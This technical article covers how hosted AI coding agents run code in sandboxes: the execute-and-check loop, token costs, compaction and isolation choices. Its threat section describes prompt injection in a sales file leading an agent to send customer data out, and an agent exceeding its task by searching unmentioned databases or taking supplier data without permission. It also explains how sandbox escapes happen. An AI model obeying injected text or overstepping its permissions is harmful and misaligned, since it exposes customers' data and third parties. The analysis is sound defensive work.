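# Running an AI agent's code in a hosted sandbox: the execute-and-check loop, what isolation guarantees, and what it leaves exposed

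## What a hosted coding agent is and what its sandbox must protect

A hosted coding agent is an AI service that carries out a task by writing programs and running them on a cloud company's machines. A customer sends an instruction, often with files. The service writes a program, runs it, reads the output, corrects the program and runs it again. Minutes or hours later, it returns finished work, such as a repaired codebase or a report with charts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer such a service to software developers. The programs run inside a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, processes, networks and computing resources the code can reach. Whether an agent is safe to use depends largely on what those limits are and whom they protect.

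### Model, harness and sandbox

A language model writes the programs, but on its own it can only take in text and produce text. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's announcement that it was connecting its chatbot to outside tools, explains that the text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to follow them.

A tool call bridges that gap. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to run a particular command, and ordinary software carries it out. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, an engineering account of OpenAI's own service, stress that the model only proposes the call. The harness is the software that passes the call to the sandbox and returns the result to the model. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness and sandbox are linked by a single function that takes the name of a tool and an input and returns a string of text.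 The user's instruction, the contents of a file and the error message of a failed program therefore all reach the model as text, which is where many of the problems described below begin.

Developers used to write the harness themselves. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes a loop that asks the model what to do, runs the tool, feeds the result back and repeats. A managed agent platform is a hosted service that takes over this work, running the model, the loop and usually the sandbox behind a single programming interface (API).

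OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of a user who wants an agent to sort photographs. The user might let the agent's commands read and change files in the pictures folder, but block all network access so that they can't send the photographs anywhere. In this example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the user's own computer, and the sandbox limits which parts of the machine the commands can access. By default, it lets commands read files broadly, because compilers and build tools need files from all over the disk. OpenAI acknowledges that configuration files containing secret keys may therefore stay readable.

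A hosted sandbox, by contrast, is a separate machine, or something that behaves like one, with a standard operating system and a few programming languages installed. The customer's exposure consists of what somebody has put into it: files, packages, network rules and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems). The platforms call this configured sandbox an environment and may keep it between requests.

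### Why the code runs before anyone has read it

A hosted coding agent has to run its code to see whether it works, so NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats the execution of arbitrary code as part of the design of such tools. In the execute-and-check loop, the model writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides whether to stop or try again. The check may be a test suite, the program's exit code, or only the model's own reading of the output.

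A person could in principle approve each command before it runs, but the amount an agent does makes that hard. Google says a typical interaction with its agent uses 100,000 to 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over several rounds of reasoning. OpenAI's service can run several commands at the same time.

Where companies did rely on approval, users disliked it. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, recalls that Windows users of Codex once had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read a file, or let the agent run everything without restriction. NVIDIA's team raises the more serious objection that people who face constant requests start to approve them without looking. OpenAI presents the sandbox as a cure for this approval fatigue, with enforced limits replacing trust in the agent's intentions. Anthropic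 similarly argues, according to Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026), that no team can rely on someone watching everything such an agent does, so the system must enforce the limits.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in arguing for fewer approval prompts, because they sell agents and their customers get more value from agents that run unattended. The argument still holds, because an approval gives no protection if nobody reads the request. NVIDIA's team still wants a person to approve every action that would breach the isolation rules, such as an unlisted network connection, and Google tells customers to verify generated code and transformed data before deploying them. With human checks only at these points, most of the code runs before a person reviews it.

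### From code interpreter to managed agent, 2023–2026

*ChatGPT plugins* (Willison, 2023), a blog post from March 23, 2023, reports OpenAI's announcement of plugins, including a code interpreter. The interpreter gave the model a working copy of Python, some temporary disk space and a session that lasted as long as the conversation. OpenAI worried mainly that generated code might have unintended effects in the real world, so it cut the interpreter off from the internet. It admitted that this made the tool less useful but called it the right initial trade-off.

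Developers got the same tool on November 6, 2023, when OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) introduced the Assistants API, in beta, with a code interpreter that could run code repeatedly until it solved a problem. Anthropic's API that year was simpler. It returned one reply from the model for each request, and the developer's own application controlled what happened next. In 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, a coding agent with a complete harness, and then released that harness as a kit for other developers, who still had to find somewhere to run it.

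The platforms of 2026 also supply the environment where the agent's code runs. On March 11, Xu and colleagues described the computer environment that OpenAI had added to its Responses API, the interface through which developers use its models. The older interpreter ran only Python, but the new shell tool gives the model a command line, so it can run programs in other languages, start a server or fetch data from the network. All of this happens inside a hosted container, a group of Linux processes with a restricted view of the system. Outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, an intermediate server that allows connections only to listed destinations.

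Anthropic followed on April 8 with a public beta of Claude Managed Agents. *Agenti Claude gestiti* (2026), the Italian edition of the launch announcement, promised sessions that work autonomously for hours. Anthropic's engineering post on how it built the service has the same date.

On May 19, *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API* (Çevik and Schmid, 2026) announced Google's preview of a service in which a single call starts an agent with its own Linux environment, able to run code, manage files and browse the web. *How Gemini Managed Agents Works under the Hood* (Schmid, 2026) explains that, behind that call, a sandbox boots and the model then reasons, runs code and reads output in a loop until the task is done. On September 10, *Introducing the Agents API* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the public beta of a fuller platform, with infrastructure meant to keep agents running for days.

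Over the same months, companies that run the models began letting customers host the sandbox elsewhere. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced self-hosted sandboxes, where the platform runs the loop and the customer, or a provider it chooses, runs the sandbox. OpenAI's Agents API offers the same choice, with nine outside sandbox companies as partners at launch. On November 12, Anthropic opened a private beta in which the customer also runs the harness and holds the credentials and session records.

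Compared with the 2023 interpreter, an agent of late 2026 can run almost any program, often has a network connection, works far longer, and may hold keys to its customer's other systems. The 2023 sandbox could contain most harm by letting nothing out, but newer sandboxes have to let some things through.

### Five sources of harmful code and three parties at risk

The simplest source of harm is a mistake by the model. It misreads a request or writes a faulty command, and the sandbox executes the command as written. NVIDIA's guidance leaves inaccurate output out of its scope and treats it as a matter for the user. But someone who gives an agent a key to a live database can hardly ignore such mistakes, because a wrong command can delete records as thoroughly as a hostile one.

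Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads, which the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. NVIDIA's team ranks it as the primary threat to coding agents and says attackers can plant it in places such as code repositories and the replies of connected tools. Anthropic had to redesign its product because of it. In the first version, the generated code ran in the same container as the access tokens, so an injected instruction only had to get the model to read its own environment. An attacker with those tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic then moved the tokens to where the sandbox couldn't reach them.

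Programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that the agent downloads from public collections. A malicious package can do harm without misleading the model, because it runs with the same access as the code the agent wrote. GitLab, which hosts software projects, warns that an agent that can connect to any domain may leak data or download a malicious package.

Another threat is the malicious customer, who rents the sandbox to misuse it. In this case the person giving the instructions is the adversary, so a model that faithfully obeys its user makes matters worse. Customers seldom think about this case because it concerns other customers, but a provider has to assume that at least one account belongs to such a person.

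Finally, to finish its task, an agent may get around an obstacle in a way its user would have forbidden, even with no attacker involved and no error in the code. In 2023, OpenAI listed "mistaken or misaligned actions" among the risks of tool use. Google now advises customers to provide only credentials whose full scope they are willing to grant, since the agent may use any credential it can access. Anthropic's engineers are wary even of narrowly limited tokens. Relying on a narrow limit means assuming the model won't manage to do more with the token than intended, and that assumption becomes less safe as models improve.

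Escaped or misdirected code can harm three parties. The first is the provider, together with its other tenants, the customers whose workloads run on the same infrastructure. They are harmed if code escapes, meaning that it gains access to the host machine or to another customer's workload. The second is the customer whose data and accounts the agent handles. The third is anyone outside whom the code can reach over the network. Xu and colleagues warn that a container with unrestricted internet access may unintentionally interact with third-party systems.

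### The sales file

Suppose an analyst at a retail company uploads a file of last quarter's orders and asks a coding agent for a report with charts. This is an ordinary request, and Çevik and Schmid use nearly the same one, a slide deck from first-quarter revenue data, to demonstrate Google's service. The file contains buyers' names, email addresses and payments, as well as comments the buyers wrote. The analyst also gives the agent a key to the company's order database so it can look up product names. The agent installs a charting package and fetches exchange rates from a public website.

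| Source of harmful code | What could happen | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The script counts refunds as sales, or a clean-up step deletes orders through the database key. A faulty retry floods the exchange-rate site with requests. | The customer; in the last case an outsider |
| Prompt injection | One buyer's comment contains an instruction to send the file to an outside address, and the model follows it. | The customer |
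| Malicious package | The charting package copies the file while it draws the charts, or attacks the host machine. | The customer; the provider and other tenants if the attack on the host succeeds |
| Malicious customer | The sales analysis is a pretext. The account holder wants to break into the host, or to attack other companies from the provider's address. | The provider and other tenants; outsiders |
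| Model that exceeds its task | March is missing from the file, so the agent searches parts of the database that nobody mentioned, or takes the figures from a supplier's system without permission. | The customer; outsiders |

Four of the five rows involve the customer, and two involve the provider's own machines. A provider that advertises strong isolation is mostly describing the barrier around its host, which has little effect on the losses listed for the customer. Whether that barrier should be a container, a small virtual machine or something in between is a separate choice.

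If the model follows the injected comment, it writes a short script that opens the sales file, which it is permitted to do because the analyst uploaded the file for that purpose. The script then sends the contents to a web address over a connection that the environment allows. No code has escaped the sandbox, and the host and other tenants are unaffected. An engineer who audited the isolation afterwards would find nothing wrong with it, even though a stranger would have the buyers' names and payments.

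According to Google's documentation, its sandbox combines isolation at the operating-system level with outbound network access that is unrestricted by default, though the customer can narrow it or switch it off. Under OpenAI's 2023 rule, the same script would have run but failed to send anything, because the interpreter had no internet connection. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that on its current platform, code an agent generates can use whatever files, credentials and network its environment makes available. The danger comes from combining confidential data with outbound network access. A sales file cannot leave through the network if the sandbox has no outbound access, and an open network is a much smaller worry for the analyst if the sandbox holds nothing confidential.

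The same data can also leak by mistake, without an attacker. An agent might send the rows to an online charting service because that is the quickest way to draw a chart.

An allowlist, which specifies the destinations that outgoing traffic may reach, would block traffic to the stranger's address and probably to the charting service. It is a useful defence, but it depends on the security of the services it lists. GitLab's analysts observe that an agent that takes over a listed service can use that service's own connections.

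If the retailer runs the sandbox on its own servers, an escape threatens the retailer's network instead of the provider's, and the allowlist becomes a firewall setting that the retailer's staff must get right. Help Net Security notes that the model still runs outside the customer's network, even in the version of Claude Managed Agents that customers host entirely themselves. Any rows of the sales file that the agent prints out to read are therefore sent to the model as part of a prompt.

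## Following one request through the execute-and-check loop

The analyst's request for a sales report reaches the platform as a single API call. In Google's *Managed agents quickstart*, the call specifies the agent, the instruction and the environment, which can be a new sandbox or an existing one. Google tracks the conversation separately from the environment, so a later call can continue the conversation in an empty sandbox or start a new conversation in a sandbox that still holds the old files. In a new conversation, the model can read those files but has no record of how it made them. OpenAI describes a similar choice in *Shell*, the guide to its command-line tool. A developer can either let OpenAI create a container for the request or specify one that is still active.

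Creating a sandbox takes time, and some requests never need one. Anthropic used to set up a container for every session before the model could start. Now the model starts at once, and the harness creates a container only when the model calls a tool that needs one. Anthropic reports that this change cut the median wait for the first piece of a reply by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%.

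The platform first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model receives for its next reply. On OpenAI's platform, according to Xu and colleagues, the context consists of the user's prompt, the state of the earlier conversation and instructions for using the tools. The model then replies with either commands to run or a final answer.

### The loop in pseudocode

Reduced to its essentials, the loop looks like this:

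```
context = tool instructions + earlier conversation + new request
sandbox = the environment named in the call, or none yet

repeat:
    if the budget has run out:
        stop and report "incomplete"
    if context is longer than the compaction threshold:
        context = compact(context)

    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context

    if reply contains no commands:
        stop and return reply

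    if there is no sandbox:
        sandbox = create_sandbox()

    for each command in reply (at the same time, if there are several):
        output, exit_code = run(command, sandbox, time_limit)
        add shorten(output) and exit_code to context
```

The exit code is a number a program returns when it ends. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure. OpenAI's loop repeats until the model replies without proposing another command, so the model normally decides when the work is finished.

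Only `run` takes place inside the sandbox, where it can use the files, packages and background programs left by earlier commands. The model and the harness work outside it. Anthropic also keeps the session log outside, so if the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event. If the container fails instead, the harness passes the failure to the model as an ordinary tool error, and the model may retry in a new container. Anthropic builds that container from a standard recipe, which wouldn't by itself restore files the agent created in the old one.

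Some tool calls run outside the sandbox. A customer can define its own functions, such as a product lookup in the order database. Google's *Antigravity agent* describes an agent that returns the status `requires_action` when the model calls one of these functions, then waits while the customer's software runs it and sends back the result. Anthropic's *Session event stream* uses the same label for paused sessions. The sandbox's limits don't apply to the customer's software, so the analyst's company has to restrict the lookup itself, for example by making it read-only.

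### A trace of four turns

Suppose the analyst uploads the orders as `orders.csv` and asks for monthly revenue with a chart. The model guesses that the file has a column called `revenue`. The run might go like this:

| Turn | What the model proposes | What happens in the sandbox | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write `report.py`, which prints the column names, adds up `revenue` by month and draws a chart. Run it. | Python stops at the line that loads the charting package. | `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'seaborn'`; exit code 1 |
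| 2 | Install `seaborn` and run the script again. | The package installs. The script prints the column names, then stops at the addition. | The installer's log; the column names, among them `amount_paid`; `KeyError: 'revenue'`; exit code 1 |
| 3 | Replace `revenue` with `amount_paid` and run the script again. | The script finishes and saves `chart.png`. | Three monthly totals; exit code 0 |
| 4 | Add up `amount_paid` directly from the file, compare the sum with the monthly totals, and confirm that the chart exists. | The sums agree and the chart is there. | A line confirming the match; the chart's file size; exit code 0 |

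The model then writes a short summary for the analyst without proposing a command, and the loop ends. A smaller sample run in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Managed Agents* follows the same pattern. The agent writes a script that saves the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, runs it, and checks the file with one more command before finishing.

Each failure used up only one turn because the error message showed what had gone wrong. With the exit code alone, the model would have had to guess. That is why OpenAI tells developers who build their own harness to preserve the output of failed commands. The installation in turn 2 needs a network connection, which OpenAI's hosted containers don't have by default.

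In the trace, the model never receives the sales file itself, only the column names and totals that the commands print. Xu and colleagues recommend this approach for cost and accuracy, since pasting all the input into the prompt is expensive and makes it hard for the model to find relevant information. They suggest leaving files in the container and putting structured data in a small database, with its tables described in the prompt, so that the model can fetch only the rows it needs.

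The check in turn 4 would catch a script that skipped some rows, but the two sums would still match if both wrongly included refunds. When the run ends, Google gives it the status `completed` and Anthropic gives the reason `end_turn`. These labels mean only that the agent has stopped, not that the report is right.

### Long output, slow commands and parallel work

Real commands often print far more than the ones in the trace. An installer or a test suite can produce thousands of lines, which fill the context with little useful information. In OpenAI's service, the model sets a cap on each command's output, and the API keeps the beginning and end and marks the gap. Xu and colleagues give a cap of 1,000 characters as an example. Keeping the end is sensible because a Python script that crashes prints its error last. But a test suite may report its single failure halfway through a long log, and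 that failure would be cut. The model can recover by saving the log to a file and searching it, which takes another turn.

OpenAI also streams output to the model while a command is still running, so that the model can decide whether to wait, run something else or finish. Customers can watch a stream too. Google sends them updates during each step and a running total of usage when a step completes. Anthropic warns that a stream delivers only the events that occur after it opens, so a client should open the stream before sending the request. After a lost connection, the client should open a new stream, fetch the full history and skip the duplicates. Streaming helps someone notice trouble and intervene, but it isn't an approval step, because a command's result appears only after the command has run.

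A command that hangs gives the model nothing new to work with. A common cause is a program waiting for someone to type an answer. OpenAI's hosted shell doesn't support interactive sessions, and OpenAI tells developers not to rely on interactive commands. It advises developers who run the shell on their own machines to report a timeout to the model, along with any output captured so far. From that partial output, the model may be able to tell whether the program stalled at the start or was just slow.

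The customer's connection also has a time limit. Several of Google's JavaScript examples set it to five minutes, but agent tasks can run longer. Google therefore offers a background mode, in which the API immediately returns an identifier and the customer's program checks the status at intervals. The customer can cancel a background run in progress.

When a customer interrupts a session on Anthropic's platform, the model stops writing its reply immediately, but the interrupt can take longer if a tool call is running. The session then reports `end_turn` as the reason it stopped, just as it does when a turn ends normally. Monitoring software that checks only this reason would record the analyst's interrupted report as finished, so it should also check for the interrupt event.

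When commands don't have to wait for each other, OpenAI's model can propose several in one reply, and the API runs them in separate sessions of the container and returns each result separately. Xu and colleagues suggest using this for searching files, fetching data and validating intermediate results. The steps in the trace couldn't have run in parallel, because the model learned the right column name only from the failure in turn 2.

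### Compaction

The context grows with every turn, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Platforms therefore use compaction, which replaces most of the history with a shorter version. Google compacts automatically at about 135,000 tokens, both to prevent errors at the token limit and to counter "context rot", a loss of focus as the history gets longer.

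OpenAI lets the developer choose how many tokens the context can reach before the server compacts it, and one of its code examples uses 200,000. After compacting the context, the server continues with the same response. The new context contains selected parts of the old one and an encrypted item that carries forward the important state and reasoning in fewer tokens. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI trains its recent models to produce this item, and Codex relies on compaction to keep long tasks going without a loss of quality. They don't give measurements for the claim about quality.

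People can't read the encrypted item, and OpenAI doesn't intend them to. If the analyst's first message said to leave customer records unchanged, nobody can read the item after compaction to check whether that instruction survived. A rule that must hold for the whole job is therefore safer as an enforced permission than as a sentence near the start of the conversation.

Compaction can also drop tools that the developer added during the conversation. OpenAI's server keeps these tools when it compacts automatically, but if the developer explicitly requests compaction, the developer has to supply them again.

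Anthropic is more open about the risk. Its engineers say that the choice of what to keep is irreversible and that it is hard to know which tokens later turns will need. They therefore store the complete session log outside the context, where the harness can fetch earlier events. Anthropic's *Session event stream* lists an event that reports a compaction, so a customer can at least see when one happened.

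The context limit can affect a model's behaviour before the model reaches it. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit, and added context resets to the harness to correct this. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the resets became useless.

Compaction shortens the conversation but doesn't change the sandbox. The script, the chart and any notes the agent saved remain on disk, and the model can read them again with a command. On a long task, an agent can write its decisions to a file in case the summary is poor.

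### What thirty turns cost

The model doesn't remember earlier requests, so the platform has to supply the whole context again each time. Let *c* be the number of tokens in the starting context, *d* the number that each turn adds, and *n* the number of turns, counting one request to the model per turn. The first request contains *c* tokens, the next *c* + *d*, and the last *c* + (*n* − 1)*d*. The total input is

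*c* + (*c* + *d*) + (*c* + 2*d*) + … + (*c* + (*n* − 1)*d*) = *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

With a starting context of 5,000 tokens, 2,000 more per turn and 30 turns, the model receives 150,000 + 870,000, or 1.02 million tokens in total. The conversation is only 63,000 tokens long on the last turn, so most of the total is earlier text sent again.

Because of the *n*² in the formula, doubling the number of turns to 60 raises the total to 3.84 million tokens, nearly four times as much. The last ten of the thirty turns use 540,000 tokens, more than the first twenty combined. An agent that is stuck therefore uses more tokens on each failed attempt than on the one before.

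By the same formula, halving what each turn adds cuts the total by 43%, which is a good reason to cap the output of commands. Halving the starting context cuts it by only 7%. If the agent can group thirty independent commands into ten turns of three parallel commands, each turn adds 6,000 tokens but the total falls to 320,000.

At this rate, the context reaches Google's threshold of 135,000 tokens after 65 turns, by which time the model has processed about 4.5 million tokens of input. This fits Google's estimate that complex jobs can accumulate 3 to 5 million tokens in a single interaction and cost up to about $5. For data processing and analysis, which includes the analyst's report, Google estimates 300,000 to 3 million input tokens and a typical cost of $0.70 to $3.25. These prices cover only the model, because Google doesn't charge for the sandbox's computing time during the preview.

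After the first compaction, total input grows in proportion to the number of turns instead of its square. The context shrinks, grows back to the threshold and shrinks again, so the average request stays roughly the same size. If compaction reduced the context to 20,000 tokens, for example, the average request would still contain about 77,500, more than fifteen times the size of the first request.

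Caching reduces the bill because the platform stores the processed beginning of a context and charges less when the next request starts with the same text. Google reports that 50 to 70% of input tokens typically come from the cache. In the thirty-turn example, about 94% of the input repeats text from the previous request, so a perfect cache would cover considerably more than that typical share.

Google doesn't explain the difference, but interruptions are one likely cause. According to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, a cache entry lasts five minutes by default. If the agent spends ten minutes on a test suite, the entry may expire, and the platform would then have to process the whole context again at a higher price. Compaction also replaces the cached text.

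### Limits on spending, time and turns

The simplest protection against a stuck loop is a budget, but platforms measure budgets differently. Google lets developers cap the tokens used per interaction, counting input, output and the model's reasoning but not cached tokens. If 60% of the input in the thirty-turn example came from the cache, only about 408,000 of the 1.02 million input tokens would count. A limit of one million tokens would not stop this job near the end, as a developer might expect, because more than half of it would remain unused.

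When the agent reaches Google's limit, the interaction stops with the status `incomplete` and keeps its files and context. The customer can continue in a new interaction, which gets its own budget. Software that automatically sends "continue" after every incomplete result therefore has no overall limit unless the developer adds one.

Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a limit on a session's cost, calculated at public list prices. Once the cost reaches the budget, the platform lets the current model request finish, makes no more, and pauses the session with its work intact. Because that last request can finish, the final cost can exceed the budget, as in a sample run from Anthropic that ended at $0.12 against a budget of $0.10. The session resumes automatically if the customer raises or removes the budget.

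Both companies check the budget between steps, so a budget won't stop a command that is already running. A script stuck for an hour uses no tokens while the model waits, although Anthropic also charges for the session's running time. The developer needs a time limit for each command and another for the whole job.

A limit on the number of turns is cruder, but it catches an agent that keeps failing while spending little time or money. In the early turns, repetition is the clearest sign of such trouble. None of these limits protects the analyst's data, because a single early command can do the damage at almost no cost.

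### How much the feedback helps

The loop comes from research that began before hosted platforms existed. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a language model alternated between written reasoning and actions, such as looking something up on Wikipedia, and read the result of each action before choosing the next. A hosted coding agent follows the same pattern, with commands as its actions.

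*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to code by having models revise their own programs. Where unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) were available, accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points. On a set of database queries without such tests, it rose by 2 to 3 points. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a model benefits more from an outside test than from rereading its own work.

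In CodeAct, the model acts by writing Python code instead of filling in a fixed format for each tool. Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) and reported success rates up to 20 percentage points higher than with the usual formats. They compared action formats, so their results don't separately measure the value of feedback.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson and colleagues (2023) accounted for the cost of the extra attempts and found that the gains from repair were often modest and sometimes absent. The same money could instead go to fresh attempts. The cost formula gives some support to this option, because a fresh attempt starts from a short context, without all the earlier failures that a repair includes.

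*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review of research on agents, argues more broadly that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing the software around the model rather than the model itself. These changes include memory, reusable instructions, standard tool interfaces, validation and feedback. The argument supports the effort companies put into harnesses, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from running the code and reading the result.

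The figures from 2023 are a poor guide to current systems. Starting with GPT‑5.2, OpenAI trains its models to use a shell and shows them examples of tool use and its effects. These models may use error messages better than their predecessors did, but they may also write correct code on the first attempt more often, which would leave fewer errors to fix using feedback.

Better training can't remove the kind of failures in the trace, because the model has to be told, or find out by running code, whether a package is installed in a particular sandbox and what a retailer has named a column in its own file.

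## Choosing the isolation boundary: containers, application kernels and microVMs

When the analyst's script opens `orders.csv`, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware and every running program. Programs also use system calls to get memory, send data over a network and start other programs. Sandboxes differ mainly in which code handles these calls, and a flaw in that code may let an attacker escape the sandbox.

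### An ordinary process

Without a sandbox, Python passes the file's path to the kernel, and the processor switches from the script to kernel code. The kernel finds the file, checks that the user who started the script may read it, and returns a number that the script uses for later reads.

This check applies to the user, not the script, so a script running on the analyst's own laptop could open anything the analyst can, including saved passwords and private keys, even if all the software works correctly. It would need a kernel flaw or a badly set permission to take over the whole machine.

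### Containers

In a container, the same host kernel handles the call with the same code, but the container adds four kinds of restriction. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes most of them and explains why Amazon still wanted something stronger.

Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the system. One namespace determines which files are visible to the script, and others do the same for running processes, user accounts and network interfaces. If the host's password file isn't in the container's view, the script has no path to it.

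Control groups limit the processor time, memory and other resources that a container's processes can use, so a script that loads far too much data can't exhaust the host's memory.

A system-call filter, called seccomp on Linux, checks each call before the kernel acts on it and rejects any call its rules don't allow. The filter receives a file's path only as a memory address, so it can't allow one file and refuse another, but it can block access to parts of the kernel that the script doesn't need. Agache and colleagues consider it the most important security boundary in a container, but they also explain that a strict filter breaks ordinary software, while a loose one leaves much of the kernel within reach. A trivial program uses 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, needed 224 in a study they cite. An agent that may install any package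 therefore needs a fairly loose filter.

The container can also run with fewer privileges. Linux divides the administrator's powers into separate capabilities, such as loading new code into the kernel, and a container can run without any of them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a hardened configuration for Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. Its sandbox runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities, can't write to its system files, and has fixed limits on processor, memory and disk use.

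Even with all four restrictions in place, a single flaw in kernel code that the filter still allows, or in the software that starts the container, can be enough for an escape. So can a setting that gives the container control over part of the host. A careful administrator can correct the settings, but nobody can rule out an undiscovered kernel flaw. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for agents, points out that such a flaw affects every container on the host.

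### gVisor

gVisor is an application kernel from Google. Its central component, the Sentry, is a program that intercepts the script's system calls and answers them with its own code. When the script opens `orders.csv`, the Sentry looks up the path, checks the permission and returns the number for later reads. If it needs something from outside, such as the file's contents on the host's disk, gVisor makes a request to the host kernel on the script's behalf. The script itself has no direct access to the host kernel.

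To escape, an attacker would normally need one flaw to take control of the Sentry and another in the host code behind the limited set of host calls the Sentry can make. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites published vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code. These don't amount to an escape, but they show that an application kernel has flaws of its own. If an administrator gives the sandbox write access to an important host folder, an attacker can damage that folder without exploiting any flaw.

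The protection sacrifices some speed and compatibility. The Sentry imitates Linux, so software that depends on an unusual detail of Linux may not work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by about 20 to 40%. The paper considers this acceptable because the agents spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each reply from the model. For the analyst's report, the overhead would be similarly small compared with the time spent waiting for the model. A large software build, which opens thousands of small files, would slow down more, since gVisor's overhead grows with the number of system calls.

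### Firecracker and Kata Containers

A microVM gives the script its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. Amazon wrote Firecracker to run microVMs for Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on shared servers.

The guest kernel handles the whole call to open `orders.csv`. If it needs data that isn't yet in memory, it requests blocks from a virtual disk by placing a request in shared memory. The Firecracker process on the host then reads those blocks from a file that holds the disk's contents, so the host receives block numbers but never the name `orders.csv`. Agache and colleagues chose this design because file-system code is large and complex, and passing only blocks keeps much of the host's file-system code out of the guest's reach.

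Amazon designed Firecracker on the assumption that an attacker already controls the guest kernel. To escape the virtual machine, the attacker must then break either the Firecracker process or KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines with the processor's help. A flaw in KVM could be enough on its own because it would be in the host kernel itself. An attacker who broke the Firecracker process would probably need a further flaw, because a wrapper called the jailer confines that process with the same tools that containers use, including a filter that permits only 24 system calls.

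The amount of code exposed to the guest also matters. In 2020, QEMU, an older and more general program for running virtual machines, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and could imitate more than 40 devices. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines and offered little beyond a disk, a network connection and a serial port. An attacker therefore has far less code to search through in Firecracker, although line counts are a crude measure of risk and both programs depend on another 120,000 lines in KVM.

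Kata Containers brings the same approach to people who already use containers. It starts each container, or each small group of containers in Kubernetes, inside a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. Kata's overhead and exposure depend on the program that runs the virtual machine. In 2020, projects of this kind mostly used QEMU, according to Agache and colleagues.

### Sandlock

Some developers want less isolation and a faster start. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that confines individual commands on a developer's own computer, without administrator rights or a container image.

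With Sandlock, the host kernel still opens the file, but a Linux feature called Landlock first compares the path with a list of permitted locations. A system-call filter blocks other dangerous operations. Some decisions depend on what the program is doing at that moment, such as which address it is connecting to. For these, the kernel pauses the call, and a supervisor process outside the sandbox allows or refuses it.

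Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on ten cases, including a read outside the permitted folders, a connection to an unlisted server and a program that exceeded its memory limit. Sandlock handled all ten as its policy required. The tests show that the rules work, but none attacked the kernel. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws, side channels and deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources from their claim, and say that a microVM remains the right choice for hostile tenants.

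Within those limits, Sandlock could prevent much of the damage that a mistaken command or a crude malicious package would do on an unprotected laptop. It offers little protection against code written to exploit the kernel, since one suitable kernel flaw would be enough to defeat it.

### Startup time and overhead

The figures below come from different machines and different years. Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock and Docker, the best-known container software, on a six-core workstation. They also list typical startup times for gVisor and Firecracker, but didn't test either. The gVisor overheads come from *Caging the Agents*, and the Firecracker overheads come from Amazon's tests in 2020.

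| Option | Startup | Overhead | Compatibility | What stays shared with other workloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 6 ms | None measurable on a Redis database; about 0.035 ms per exchange when the supervisor checks traffic | Python, Node, make and pytest ran unmodified; needs Linux 6.12 or later | The whole host kernel and the hardware |
| Docker container | About 300 ms | Redis ran at about 76% of normal speed | Most Linux software, unless the filter blocks a call it needs | The whole host kernel, including its cache of recently read files, and the hardware |
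| gVisor | About 200 ms | 2–5 ms per new connection; sequential reads 20–40% slower | Most common software, with failures where it relies on unusual system calls | A small part of the host kernel, and the hardware |
| Firecracker | About 100–125 ms | About 3 MB of memory per microVM; roughly a third of the host's network speed | Linux software that needs no special hardware; the host must support KVM | KVM, the host's disk and network code, and the hardware |

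The startup measurements that make Firecracker appear faster than Docker cover different steps. Docker's time includes preparing the container's files and namespaces. Amazon's detailed boot tests of Firecracker ended when the guest kernel launched its first process, before any useful program had loaded. They also used a kernel without unneeded drivers, and Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer.

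These differences rarely matter for a hosted agent, because the platform usually keeps one sandbox for the whole job, so thirty commands incur the startup time only once. If each command ran in a new sandbox, startup would add about nine seconds to the job with Docker and less than a fifth of a second with Sandlock. Sandlock was designed for agents that run many short commands on a laptop.

A busy provider can also hide the startup delay. Lambda keeps a few spare microVMs running, and because each takes 125 milliseconds to start, it needs on average one spare for every eight new microVMs per second.

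Memory affects a provider's costs more. For a thousand microVMs, Firecracker's own processes would need about 3 GB and QEMU's about 131 GB. These figures exclude the guest kernels, which use part of the memory allocated to each microVM.

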